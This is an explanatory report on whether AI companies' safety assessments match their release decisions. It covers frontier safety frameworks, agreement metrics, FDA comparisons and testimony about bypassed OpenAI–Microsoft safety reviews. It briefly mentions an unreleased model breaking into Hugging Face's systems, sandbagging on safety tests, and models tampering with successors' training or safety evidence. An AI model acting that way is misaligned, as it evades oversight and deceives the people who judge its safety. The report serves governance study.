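# Agreement between recorded safety assessments and AI release decisions

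## Safety assessments, sign-offs and release decisions

Before releasing each major model, the companies that build the most capable AI models test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems without human guidance. Staff then write an assessment record, which states what they found and how dangerous they judge the model to be. A named person or committee approves the release, which is the sign-off. The company then releases the model, releases it with limits, keeps it for its own staff, delays it or withholds it. This decision may not match the written assessment.

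Many large developers have published a safety framework, a policy that sets out which safeguards and decisions each level of dangerous capability requires. A threshold is the level at which the developer must add safeguards or halt. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, compares the policies of the twelve developers that had one. All twelve provided for some kind of oversight. By METR's count, nine set conditions for stopping a release and eight set conditions for stopping development. The policies began as voluntary promises, but California and the European Union now attach legal duties to some of them.

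### One model's path through OpenAI

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for hacking ability before releasing it on 3 September 2026. On 6 August, after several days of internal evaluations, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical ability, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). By 1 September, after more tests, it had given the model a firm Critical rating, which no earlier OpenAI model had received. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, with the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person directing each step.

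OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the rules for these steps. It covers three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that accelerates AI research. A model counts as High if it significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and as Critical if it opens an unprecedented one. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. High models need adequate safeguards before release, while Critical models also need them during development.

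Testing starts with automated evaluations. Staff decide in advance which scores would indicate that the model has crossed a threshold. They test a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, because a determined attacker would get around refusals. They compile the results in a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from several parts of the company. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. If the evidence is weak, it can ask for a deeper study, such as laboratory trials or attacks on the model by human experts.

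A second document, the Safeguards Report, describes how the planned release could lead to severe harm, which safeguard addresses each route, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose other conditions. These options do not include an outright refusal, and the group commits to keeping its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". An objection at OpenAI will therefore tend to be a request for conditions, which a count of refusals would miss.

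Who assesses catastrophic risk at OpenAI is disputed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI denies this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only advises. Every final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk, is made by OpenAI's "Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership appoints the group's members for a year at a time, as well as its chair, who has the final say within the group. Leadership may also decide without the group's participation, which OpenAI states "for the avoidance of doubt". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review a decision and require reports on it, and the board can reverse it. This oversight is the only effective check in the process, and it works only if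 the directors learn of a disagreement in time.

In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for Californian and European law, OpenAI undertakes to add to the sign-off a written record of why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might stop holding. The directors of OpenAI Ireland also oversee the process for European purposes. When OpenAI (2026) published this companion in May 2026, it still described the Preparedness Framework, which dates from April 2025, as the foundation. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, but the posts on OpenAI's *Safety* news page from 7 October to 9 November include no new version.

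### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) centres on a Risk Report, which covers the company's models together and appears every three to six months. In-house experts assess the risks and draft the report. Other staff, and usually some trusted outsiders, criticise the draft. The report and the criticism then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. Both approve the report, and together they decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or release based on it. The policy has no rule for what happens if they disagree.

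Afterwards they send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that chooses some of the company's directors. The procedure gives neither body explicit power to reverse the decision, though a board can ordinarily overrule its chief executive.

The one exception involves what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that a developer's model adds little danger because competitors' models pose the same danger anyway. If this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. Requiring the strictest sign-off here seems sensible, since almost any company in a race could make the argument about almost any model.

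Anthropic writes Risk Reports on a schedule, so a single release often has no Risk Report of its own. It covers such releases with a system card, a public document that describes one model's tests, risks and safeguards. It also promises a separate risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has analysed before. The record for a given release may therefore be spread across two or three documents with different dates, and one Risk Report approval can cover several models.

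Google DeepMind bases its release process on thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. METR quotes the company as describing these as levels at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. There are separate levels for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment, meaning a model that pursues aims its developers did not intend. When a model reaches one of these levels, the safety assessment is recorded as a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the mitigations have reduced the risk enough. A governance body inside the company reviews the safety case before general release. OpenAI's advisory group instead starts from test scores and a list of safeguards.

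### What outsiders get to read

| Document | Developer | Contents | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities Report | OpenAI | Test results, set against the thresholds | Safety Advisory Group; employees can ask for a summary |
| Safeguards Report | OpenAI | Routes to harm, safeguards, remaining risk | Safety Advisory Group |
| Safety and Security Model Report | OpenAI | Results of the risk assessment that the law requires | OpenAI publishes details in system cards or other launch documents |
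| Risk Report | Anthropic | Risks of the models together, with the case for going ahead | In full, at least 200 employees; with few redactions, all regular-clearance staff; with disclosed redactions, the public |
| System card | OpenAI, Anthropic | One model's tests, risks and safeguards | The public, usually at release |

OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results for each tracked danger, its reasons for the decision and any other decisive context, with redactions where it sees a need. It does not promise to publish the advisory group's recommendation, though employees may ask for a summary. Anthropic sends internal criticism of a Risk Report to its board and the Trust, but likewise does not promise to publish it. Readers of the public documents can therefore learn what a company decided and its reasons, but usually cannot tell whether anyone inside advised otherwise.

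### Release and internal deployment

OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers while it prepared a version for everyone else, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). A developer can restrict who has access, as here, or how the model behaves, for example by training it to refuse certain requests. A company can also delay a release until it has met some condition, or withhold the model, which means dropping the plan to release it, at least in that form.

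None of this settles how the company uses the model internally. Internal deployment, meaning use by the developer's own staff and systems, can begin long before customers get access, or even if they never do. Public release creates a risk of misuse by strangers, while the risks of internal use arise because the model operates alongside the company's own code and security systems. Anthropic is also concerned that a model used inside an AI company could tamper with the training of its successors, or with the evidence that staff use to judge whether models are safe.

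The rules partly reflect this difference. For a model with High hacking ability, OpenAI requires safeguards against malicious users before it offers the model to outsiders, and safeguards against the model itself before large-scale use by its own staff, so it may approve one use and hold back the other. After one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with access to the internet. It then reviewed the workloads one by one. That decision did not involve a product launch. When OpenAI released Astra, its *Safety overview* listed stricter isolation of internal work on the model as a separate step.

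The public record on internal models may also come late by design. Anthropic allows itself 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed. Its next Risk Report must revisit such decisions and consider whether they still look reasonable.

### Six relations between record and decision

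A release decision can stand in six relations to the assessment record. The examples are invented.

| Relation | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | The company does what the reviewers recommended | The committee finds the safeguards sufficient, and the chief executive releases the model with those safeguards. |
| Followed with conditions | The reviewers accept release only with limits, and the company applies them | The committee objects to one feature, and the company launches without it. |
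| Overridden | The reviewers advise against release, and the company releases anyway | The committee asks for another month to repair a filter, and the chief executive launches on Friday. |
| Bypassed | The company releases without a review that its own rules required | A product team switches on a new model for paying customers and never tells the committee. |
| Decided before the record was finished | The company commits itself while the assessors are still at work | The company launches on 1 March, and the testers file their report on 8 March. |
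| Followed only because the threshold was changed | The model fails the old rule and passes a new one | A model scores 62 against a limit of 60, the company raises the limit to 70, and it launches. |

OpenAI's rules leave a good deal of room for release decisions that go against safety advice or are made without a review. The chief executive may reject the advisory group's recommendation. OpenAI also exempts most models that it distils or fine-tunes from one it has already cleared, and the advisory group decides whether a model is covered when that is unclear. If Leadership used its power to decide without the group, the company would skip the advice but arguably still follow the letter of its policy.

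An early decision is the hardest of the six to spot. Suppose the company fixes a launch date, and the assessors finish a week after the launch and find nothing wrong. The decision agrees with the record, and a reader has to compare the dates to see that the record could not have influenced it. Changed thresholds need similar care, because a company can have good reasons to revise a threshold that no longer reflects the danger. The sixth relation applies only where the old threshold would have stopped the release.

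By OpenAI's account, Astra looks like a case of "followed with conditions", because OpenAI rated it Critical, strengthened its protections and limited the riskiest features to a few testers. However, the 2025 framework has a stricter rule for Critical hacking ability. OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused a significant share of its Astra work in August, as the Free Press Journal reported, and strengthened the safeguards before release. But the framework sets out controls only for High models, so whether Astra counts as a match depends on whether safeguards that OpenAI specified outside the framework satisfy its rule.

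### A matching decision and a true record

All six relations concern whether the company acted on what its reviewers wrote, not whether the reviewers were right. For example, a tester might set up a hacking test wrongly, so that a dangerous model scores low. If the committee recommends release because of the low score and the chief executive agrees, everyone has followed the procedure and the decision matches the record, but the record is false. Similarly, if an overcautious committee advises against releasing a harmless model and the chief executive releases it anyway, this is still an override, even though nobody comes to harm.

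Safety records can be wrong even when everyone reports honestly. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. It also lists "sandbagging", where a model performs differently in a safety test than it would in real use, among the risks it studies. On 22 September 2026, nineteen days after Astra's release, OpenAI (2026) revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a set of tests about health, because it had misconfigured the earlier evaluations. The error probably had no bearing on the release, since health advice is not one of the three dangers that the Preparedness Framework tracks, but the same mistake in a hacking test could have changed the model's rating.

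A record that was accurate when written can also become wrong later. For models under EU law, OpenAI commits to updating the Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to think that the basis for accepting the risk has been materially undermined, for instance by further training or a serious incident.

An outsider with access can check the plain facts in a safety record, such as which tests the staff ran, what the scores were and whether a filter was switched on. The overall judgment of risk is harder to check, because a model that has caused no disaster may still have been unsafe. It is also less clear what would make a precautionary rating true. OpenAI treated the reasoning model in GPT-5 as High for biological and chemical risk, but acknowledged in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.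 If it later turned out that the model could not, the rating would have been too high, but the record would still have been an honest account of the evidence.

About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to review whether it followed its main procedures, but not the substantive outcomes. Different external reviewers assess whether a Risk Report's reasoning and claims are sound. Their review is mandatory only if the Trust requests it, or if the report covers a model that has reached Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information that matters for judging the risk. Even then, the reviewers receive the report after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it.

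## How agreement can be measured

The simplest way to compare safety reviews with release decisions is to calculate the percentage of cases in which the company did what its reviewers advised. That percentage can be high even if the company ignores nearly every warning, because most reviews may well end in approval, and a company that wants to launch can easily follow an approval.

### A worked example

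Suppose a developer holds 50 reviews over several years. The reviewers advise release in 45 of them, and the developer releases all 45 models. They advise against release in the other five, and the developer releases four of those models anyway.

| Invented example | Released | Not released | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers advised release | 45 | 0 | 45 |
| Reviewers advised against release | 4 | 1 | 5 |
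| Total | 49 | 1 | 50 |

Raw agreement is the share of reviews in which the advice and the decision match. Here they match 45 + 1 = 46 times out of 50, or 92%. The company could truthfully announce that it follows its safety reviewers more than nine times out of ten.

The override rate is the share of reviews advising against release after which the company released anyway. Here it is 4 out of 5, or 80%. It leaves out the 45 favourable reviews and is the better measure of whether a warning stops a release.

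Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, uses all 50 reviews but discounts the agreement that would arise by chance. "Chance" here means that the company releases the same number of models but picks them without looking at the advice. The reviewers favour release in 90% of cases, and the company releases 98% of its models. If the two were unrelated, they would agree on release in 0.90 × 0.98 = 88.2% of cases and on holding back in 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.2%, which makes 88.4% in all. Kappa divides the agreement above that level by the most that was possible above it:

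κ = (0.92 − 0.884) / (1 − 0.884) = 0.036 / 0.116 ≈ 0.31

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If the company had also released the fifth model, it would have ignored every warning it received. Raw agreement would have dropped only from 92% to 90%, but kappa would have fallen to 0 and the override rate would have risen to 100%.

Raw agreement also does not show the direction of disagreement. A more cautious company with the same 50 reviews might heed all five warnings and also hold back four models that its reviewers had cleared. Its raw agreement would again be 92%, but its override rate would be 0% and its kappa about 0.67.

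The override rate is usually based on few cases, so in the example a single different decision would change it by 20 percentage points. A standard 95% confidence interval for four out of five extends from about 28% to over 99%, which is so wide that the bare counts are more informative than the percentage. The rate also leaves out bypasses, which never enter the table, so a company could improve its rate by consulting its reviewers less. An early decision or a loosened threshold may even count as agreement.

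Cohen designed kappa for two people who classify the same items independently, but executives usually read the advice before they decide. Kappa can measure how closely their decisions match the advice, but not whether the advice caused them.

### Votes and decisions at the US drug regulator

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which medicines may be sold in the United States, leaves the kind of record used to calculate these measures. Before a decision, it can ask an advisory committee, made up mostly of independent experts, to hold a nonbinding vote on a question. The meetings are open to the public by law, the minutes give the question and the result, and public databases show which drugs the FDA later approved.

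*When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan, 2019) reports that FDA advisory committees met 759 times between 2008 and 2015 and voted at 404 of those meetings. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) analysed 376 of the voting meetings, which covered both drugs and medical devices. The FDA went against the committee in 22% of them. It was stricter than the committee in 62 of those cases, about three quarters, and more lenient in the other 21.

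The override rate should be calculated as the share of unfavourable recommendations that were followed by a more lenient decision. MedCity News' *FDA often goes against advisory committee recommendations when votes are divided* (2019) reports that the FDA was stricter in 23% of cases after a favourable recommendation and more lenient "in 19 percent of cases". The 19% can only refer to unfavourable recommendations, because the 21 more lenient decisions are less than 6% of all 376 cases. The FDA's override rate in the period covered was therefore about 19%.

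Even this figure combines types of decision with very different results. Only 27 of the 376 meetings concerned safety actions, such as adding a warning to a label or withdrawing a product. Zhang told Brennan that the FDA departed from the advice in 13 of these, and that in 12 of the 13 it failed to take the recommended step within a year. Safety meetings were therefore 7% of the total but produced more than half of the lenient decisions. An organisation may mostly follow advice about new products but still be slow to act on warnings about products already on the market. It would therefore make sense to count AI developers' launch decisions separately from their decisions about models that customers already use.

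*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covers drug committee meetings from 2010 to 2021. Of 409 meetings, 298 produced a vote that could be compared with an FDA action. The vote and the action matched in 262 cases, or 88%. When they differed, the FDA had usually approved a drug that its advisers had voted against, the reverse of what Zhang and colleagues found.

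Much of the conflict comes down to when the researchers looked. Zhang and colleagues followed each case for one year. For new drugs, Daval and colleagues give the counts both one year after the vote and on 30 November 2022, by which time an average of more than seven years had passed. Their counts also yield the override rate and kappa:

| New drugs | One year after the vote | By 30 November 2022 |
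|---|---|---|
| Approved after a favourable vote | 127 of 149 | 142 of 147 |
| Approved after an unfavourable vote | 8 of 66 | 20 of 60 |
| Raw agreement | 86% | 88% |
| Override rate | 12% | 33% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.69 | 0.68 |

The later column leaves out eight votes because a second vote on the same drug replaced them. Raw agreement and kappa barely change between the two dates, but the override rate nearly triples. The most common kind of disagreement also changes. After one year, the FDA had held back 22 drugs that its advisers supported and approved 8 that they opposed. By late 2022, it had held back 5 and approved 20. Drugs approved after a favourable vote typically waited 74 days, compared with 700 days for those approved after an unfavourable one.

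With a long follow-up, some cautious delays are counted as agreement and some heeded warnings look like overrides. For example, if reviewers wanted an AI model held for two months and the company waited that long before releasing it, someone who checks after a year may still count the release as an override. A count of AI decisions would need the date of the advice, the date of the release and whatever the reviewers wanted done in between.

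The invented developer has higher raw agreement than the FDA, at 92% against 86%. But one year after each vote, the FDA had followed 58 of 66 unfavourable votes, while the developer followed one of five.

Other studies of the FDA give broadly similar levels of agreement. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that the agency followed the recommendations of 75 of 88 drug committees (85%) within a year, counting tied votes as disagreement. Daval and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of 28% disagreement for new drugs from 1997 to 2006.

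High agreement does not prove that the committees have much influence. Daval and colleagues suggest that the FDA may often find its advisers persuasive, but the advisers may also simply predict what the agency was going to do, or the agency may organise committees in ways that favour the decision it wants. The FDA also consults its committees less than it used to. The number of drug committee meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021, and another study they cite found that the share of new drugs reviewed by a committee before approval fell from over half in 2010 to 6% in 2021. The FDA may choose whether to convene a committee, so approving a drug without one is not strictly a bypass, but the steady 88% agreement rate is less informative because it covers a shrinking share of decisions.

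### When overruling advisers is legitimate

Some disagreement is to be expected, because only the FDA, not its committees, answers for the agency's decisions. The agency may also know things that the advisers did not. In 2019, for example, a committee voted 8 to 5 to delay approval of selinexor, a drug for multiple myeloma, until a larger trial had finished. The FDA approved it anyway, relying partly on confidential early data from that trial, as MedCity News reports. Critics said that the FDA should have waited until the data were public, and that the drug was too toxic to approve on the available evidence.

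In other cases the evidence changes after the vote. Advisers wanted the FDA to wait for trial results before deciding on a new use of the cancer drug pembrolizumab, and the FDA approved that use after the results arrived. A table comparing only the vote and the final decision would show this as approval against advice, even though the agency did what the advisers had asked. Daval and colleagues warn against treating every mismatch as an overruling, because many of the approvals came years after the vote.

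The size of the majority also matters. Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA disagreed with its advisory committees more often when the committee was divided. This is reassuring, because an 8 to 5 vote shows that informed people can reach either conclusion. It is harder to defend overruling a nearly unanimous committee, as the FDA did when it approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab.

A decision-maker who claims to have new evidence but does not show it to the advisers should raise suspicion. Daval and colleagues found that the FDA rarely reconvened a committee before approving a drug that the committee had rejected. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of the research on the agency, interprets this as a way of managing reputational risk and avoiding outside scrutiny. That may be right, but the counts don't show why the FDA seldom went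 back, and a second meeting also takes time and money.

None of these rates can serve as a benchmark for AI developers. The FDA does not sell the drugs it approves, and its committees consist largely of outsiders who vote in public. OpenAI's chief executive has the final say on launches that the company profits from. An AI executive who overrules a safety committee may well have good reasons, such as a repaired safeguard or a faulty test. But because the conflict of interest is stronger than at the FDA, it is more important that the executive write those reasons down and let the reviewers answer them.

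### What is missing for AI

No public list shows every safety review that AI developers carried out, what the reviewers advised and what the company then did. Without such a list, neither the override rate nor kappa can be calculated. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence written with guidance from over 100 experts, found that outside assessments of whether developers comply with their safety frameworks "remain limited", partly because most frameworks are new, little information is public and there are no standardised external audits. It also found a lack of evidence on how far companies keep their voluntary commitments. Anthropic's yearly outside review provides little of this evidence because it covers only procedures.

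Microsoft has come closest to publishing a real count. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) reports more than 450 reviews of "Sensitive Uses" and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026. The previous report, *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), says the company had reviewed every flagship model added to its Azure OpenAI Service and every release of Phi, its own family of models. Calculating an override rate would also require knowing how many reviews ended in advice against release, and in how many of those cases Microsoft released anyway. Even then, most of the reviews concern products and features rather than decisions to release new frontier models.

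Researchers can calculate rates where the public record is complete. *Silent Revision* (2026) collects every public version of twelve developers' safety frameworks and measures the share of material changes that the developers' announcements leave out. Anyone can find the changes in the denominator by comparing two versions of a document, but such comparisons cannot reveal advice that stayed inside a company.

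Anyone who obtained the internal records would still have to sort them into "release" and "do not release". This was fairly easy for the FDA because the committees voted on a set question, but AI safety frameworks are vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every developer below 25% on how well it defined the risk it would tolerate, and found that thresholds often depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". If a policy requires the risk to be acceptable and a reviewer calls it serious but manageable, two researchers could easily disagree about whether the reviewer advised against release.

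Safeguards also make the sorting harder. Reviewers may find a model dangerous when it answers every request but acceptable once filters are in place. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that developers should publish both results, because either alone can mislead. A researcher with only the earlier result would record the release as an override, and with only the later result would miss that the reviewers had forced a change.

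Sometimes agreement is unclear even when both stages are considered. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, took six hours to find a general way around the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI says it fixed the problem, but the institute could not verify the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Whether OpenAI heeded the institute's finding depends on whether the fix worked.

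#### Models that nobody outside sees

Outsiders mostly learn about models that companies release. In the invented example, they would see 49 launches and never hear of the one model that the company held back. If former employees revealed all four overrides, the apparent override rate would be four out of four, or 100%. If nobody talked, outsiders would see no overrides. The true rate is four out of five, or 80%, and outsiders would get it wrong in both cases because their data was incomplete.

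The distortion can be much larger. If the developer had also quietly dropped 15 other models on its reviewers' advice, it would have received 20 warnings and overridden four, an override rate of 20%. Leaks and lawsuits would still reveal the same four cases. An override rate therefore cannot be calculated from a collection of scandals, however well documented, or from a collection of models that companies have announced they withheld.

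Public knowledge of unreleased models often comes from unnamed staff. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for the November 2026 Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. The employees' fears may be justified, but a fear voiced to a journalist is not an assessment record. It can go into the table only if someone also knows what the reviewers wrote and what the company decided.

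Internal deployment needs its own column, because the label "not released" can mislead. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* reports an Anthropic spokesperson's response that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". If reviewers object to any use of a model and the company withholds it from customers but gives it to its own engineers, the company has followed only part of their advice.

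#### Advice that changes before anyone records it

Reviewers who expect to be overruled may soften the advice they record. Suppose they had written "release with extra monitoring" instead of "do not release" in the four overridden reviews, and the company had added the monitoring. The company would have released the same four models, but raw agreement would be 100% and the override rate 0%.

The OpenAI advisory group has committed to making undisruptive recommendations, which is one reason to expect some softening, but there is little direct evidence of it. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with major launches, resigned in October 2026 and wrote that the company was failing to take the care he thought necessary. In the passages quoted in Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'*, he criticises OpenAI's pace and culture but does not claim that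 anyone softened a report.

The FDA studies have a milder version of the problem. Zhang acknowledged to Brennan that reducing each meeting to a single yes-or-no question loses the hesitation members express when they vote. Researchers can still look for that hesitation in the FDA's public records. For AI, they would need the drafts and messages that came before the final recommendation.

### The claim that companies override 73% of evaluations

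Daily AI Bites' *SAFETY COLLAPSE*, a post dated 17 April 2026, claims that "73% of safety evaluations were overridden or modified" at leading AI companies. It attributes the figure to an investigation by an outlet called The Editorial, supposedly based on internal documents and interviews with more than two dozen current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

The post reproduces no documents and does not explain how the percentage was calculated. Several web and news searches found neither the original article nor a website for the outlet. The investigation may have taken place, but the percentage cannot be checked without the article or the documents.

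The post also does not give the total number of evaluations, so the 73% could be eight cases out of eleven or 730 out of a thousand. Nor does it give the number from each company, how they were chosen or which years they cover. If employees supplied the cases they found most alarming, the percentage would be weak evidence about ordinary reviews.

The phrase "overridden or modified" would be a problem even if the count were sound. It would also describe a company that never overrode its reviewers, but whose reviewers updated 73 of 100 assessments after engineers repaired a safeguard. The post also claims that nearly three in four reviews "resulted in deployment despite initial recommendations for delay", which counts the modified evaluations as overrides. This implies that reviewers initially recommended delay in at least 73% of cases, an extraordinary claim for which the post offers no support.

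The post gives little reason to trust it. It ends with stock advice on connecting AI agents to a company's existing systems, which is unrelated to the alleged investigation. Without the documents, the method or the number of reviews, the 73% figure is not evidence of how often AI developers override their safety reviewers.

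## Testimony and press reports of bypassed or overruled reviews

People who worked at OpenAI or sat on its board have described, some of them under oath, occasions when the company or its partner Microsoft bypassed a safety review or tried to. Most of these accounts involve the Deployment Safety Board, a joint OpenAI–Microsoft body that was supposed to review new models before release.

Microsoft (2023) described the arrangement in a paper for that year's AI Safety Summit in Britain. The companies established the safety board's procedures in 2021 and agreed on capability thresholds. A model that reached a threshold triggered a review before its first release or its later use in a product. Staff recorded the assessment in detailed papers on how they had identified, measured and managed the model's risks. Microsoft then reviewed the finished product separately, because it could add filters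 and other protections at that stage. By late 2023, the safety board had reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4.

The rigor of these reviews is harder to judge. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to The Verge's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024, said in a New York Times article reprinted by the NZ Herald that safety procedures such as the board rarely seemed to slow anything down.

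### What the directors heard about GPT-4

In the winter of 2022, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the company's directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the documents and learned that the safety board had approved only one. The story comes from Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who drew on insider accounts for a book about OpenAI. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises the excerpt her newspaper published.

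It is unclear from Hagey's account, as summarised, whether OpenAI released the other two features without approval or waited for it. Releasing them without approval would have been a bypass. If OpenAI waited, it followed its procedure and only the directors were misinformed. The error mattered in either case, because directors who believe a review is complete have no reason to ask about it.

Toner later voted to dismiss Altman, so her account also helps justify her own decision. However, her claim is about paperwork, so anyone with access to the safety board's files could check it. Altman may have made an honest mistake, such as treating a favourable discussion as an approval. Toner has said that he gave the directors false information about safety processes more than once and, if she is right, a single mistake is a less likely explanation.

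When the directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, they said only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them and did not mention the safety board. The Verge later asked Altman why the directors had lost trust in him, and he said they were the better people to ask.

### The test of GPT-4 in India

In 2022, Microsoft quietly tested a new version of its Bing search engine on users in India. Kokotajlo, who knew of the test only from others, made it public in June 2024. He said that some OpenAI employees believed the new Bing contained GPT-4, and that someone had told him Microsoft did not have the safety board's approval. By his account, the board learned of the test from a series of reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from offering it more widely.

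Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw denied this, saying that the Indian tests had used neither GPT-4 nor any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had reviewed and approved it. In 2023, the company had told Semafor that it began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that the Bing test was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article.

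Platformer's caution was reasonable in 2024, but Microsoft has since dropped its denial. In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the New Yorker that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without clearance from the safety board. Their investigation drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) says Microsoft has now confirmed that it used GPT-4 there. Microsoft confirmed only the use of the model, so the evidence that the test lacked approval is the New Yorker's reporting and the testimony of former staff.

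Rosie Campbell, one of those former staff, testified at the Musk trial that Microsoft had deployed the model before the safety board evaluated it. AIChief reports that she did not think this model posed a significant risk. She objected because she wanted OpenAI to set strong precedents while the stakes were low, so that people could rely on the process once models became more powerful. This is a good reason to record a bypass even when no harm follows. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, OpenAI's lawyers got her to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, the AI company Musk founded. That comparison has no bearing on whether Microsoft skipped the review.

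The accounts conflict over OpenAI's part. In Madhyamam's summary, OpenAI advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead anyway, yet nobody disclosed the test to OpenAI's leadership at the time. Both statements can be true if the advice came from more junior staff, or if "leadership" means the directors. The second reading fits Hagey's account, in which Altman failed to tell the directors about the test. One of them, Tasha McCauley, heard about it informally after a board meeting where Altman had not mentioned it. The commentator thezvi writes in *OpenAI #12*, a summary of Hagey's article, that Altman "allowed" Microsoft to run the test, a claim that does not appear in the other accounts.

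Microsoft appears to have bypassed the review. If OpenAI did advise against the test, Microsoft also acted against its partner's advice. Shaw's reference to a "predecessor" of the safety board leaves some doubt about which rules applied in 2022. But Microsoft dates the joint review procedures to 2021, so it would struggle to argue that no review process existed then.

Microsoft's wider launch of the Bing chatbot in early 2023 was a separate decision. The Wall Street Journal reported that year that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of building a chatbot on the unreleased GPT-4, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*. In its paper for the British summit, Microsoft described working with OpenAI to have testers attack the model extensively, then running several rounds of tests on the product itself. It also released the chatbot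 in stages and limited replies per session. The warning and the approval are compatible, because reviewers can clear a product while their colleagues still have doubts. If OpenAI gave its warning outside the formal review, the assessment record may not include it.

### Murati's testimony about a legal exemption

In the best-supported of the three episodes, the review went ahead. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024, described the episode under oath in a video deposition used in the Musk trial on 6 May 2026. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the safety board. A lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, and she answered no.

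Murati checked with Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI as general counsel in 2021 and is now its chief strategy officer. She testified that Kwon's account did not match Sam Altman's. As a precaution, she had the safety board review the model anyway (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*).

Hagey had told much the same story a year before the trial. In her version, the model was GPT-4 Turbo, and OpenAI's head lawyer denied saying it was exempt. According to Futurism's *Trial by Fire*, her book also describes a Slack message in which Altman made the claim, and a screenshot of it that Murati gave to the directors. If the screenshot is genuine, it is a written record of what Altman told Murati. Murati's sworn statement that the model went through the safety board is better evidence than thezvi's account, which reads as though OpenAI had decided to skip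 the review.

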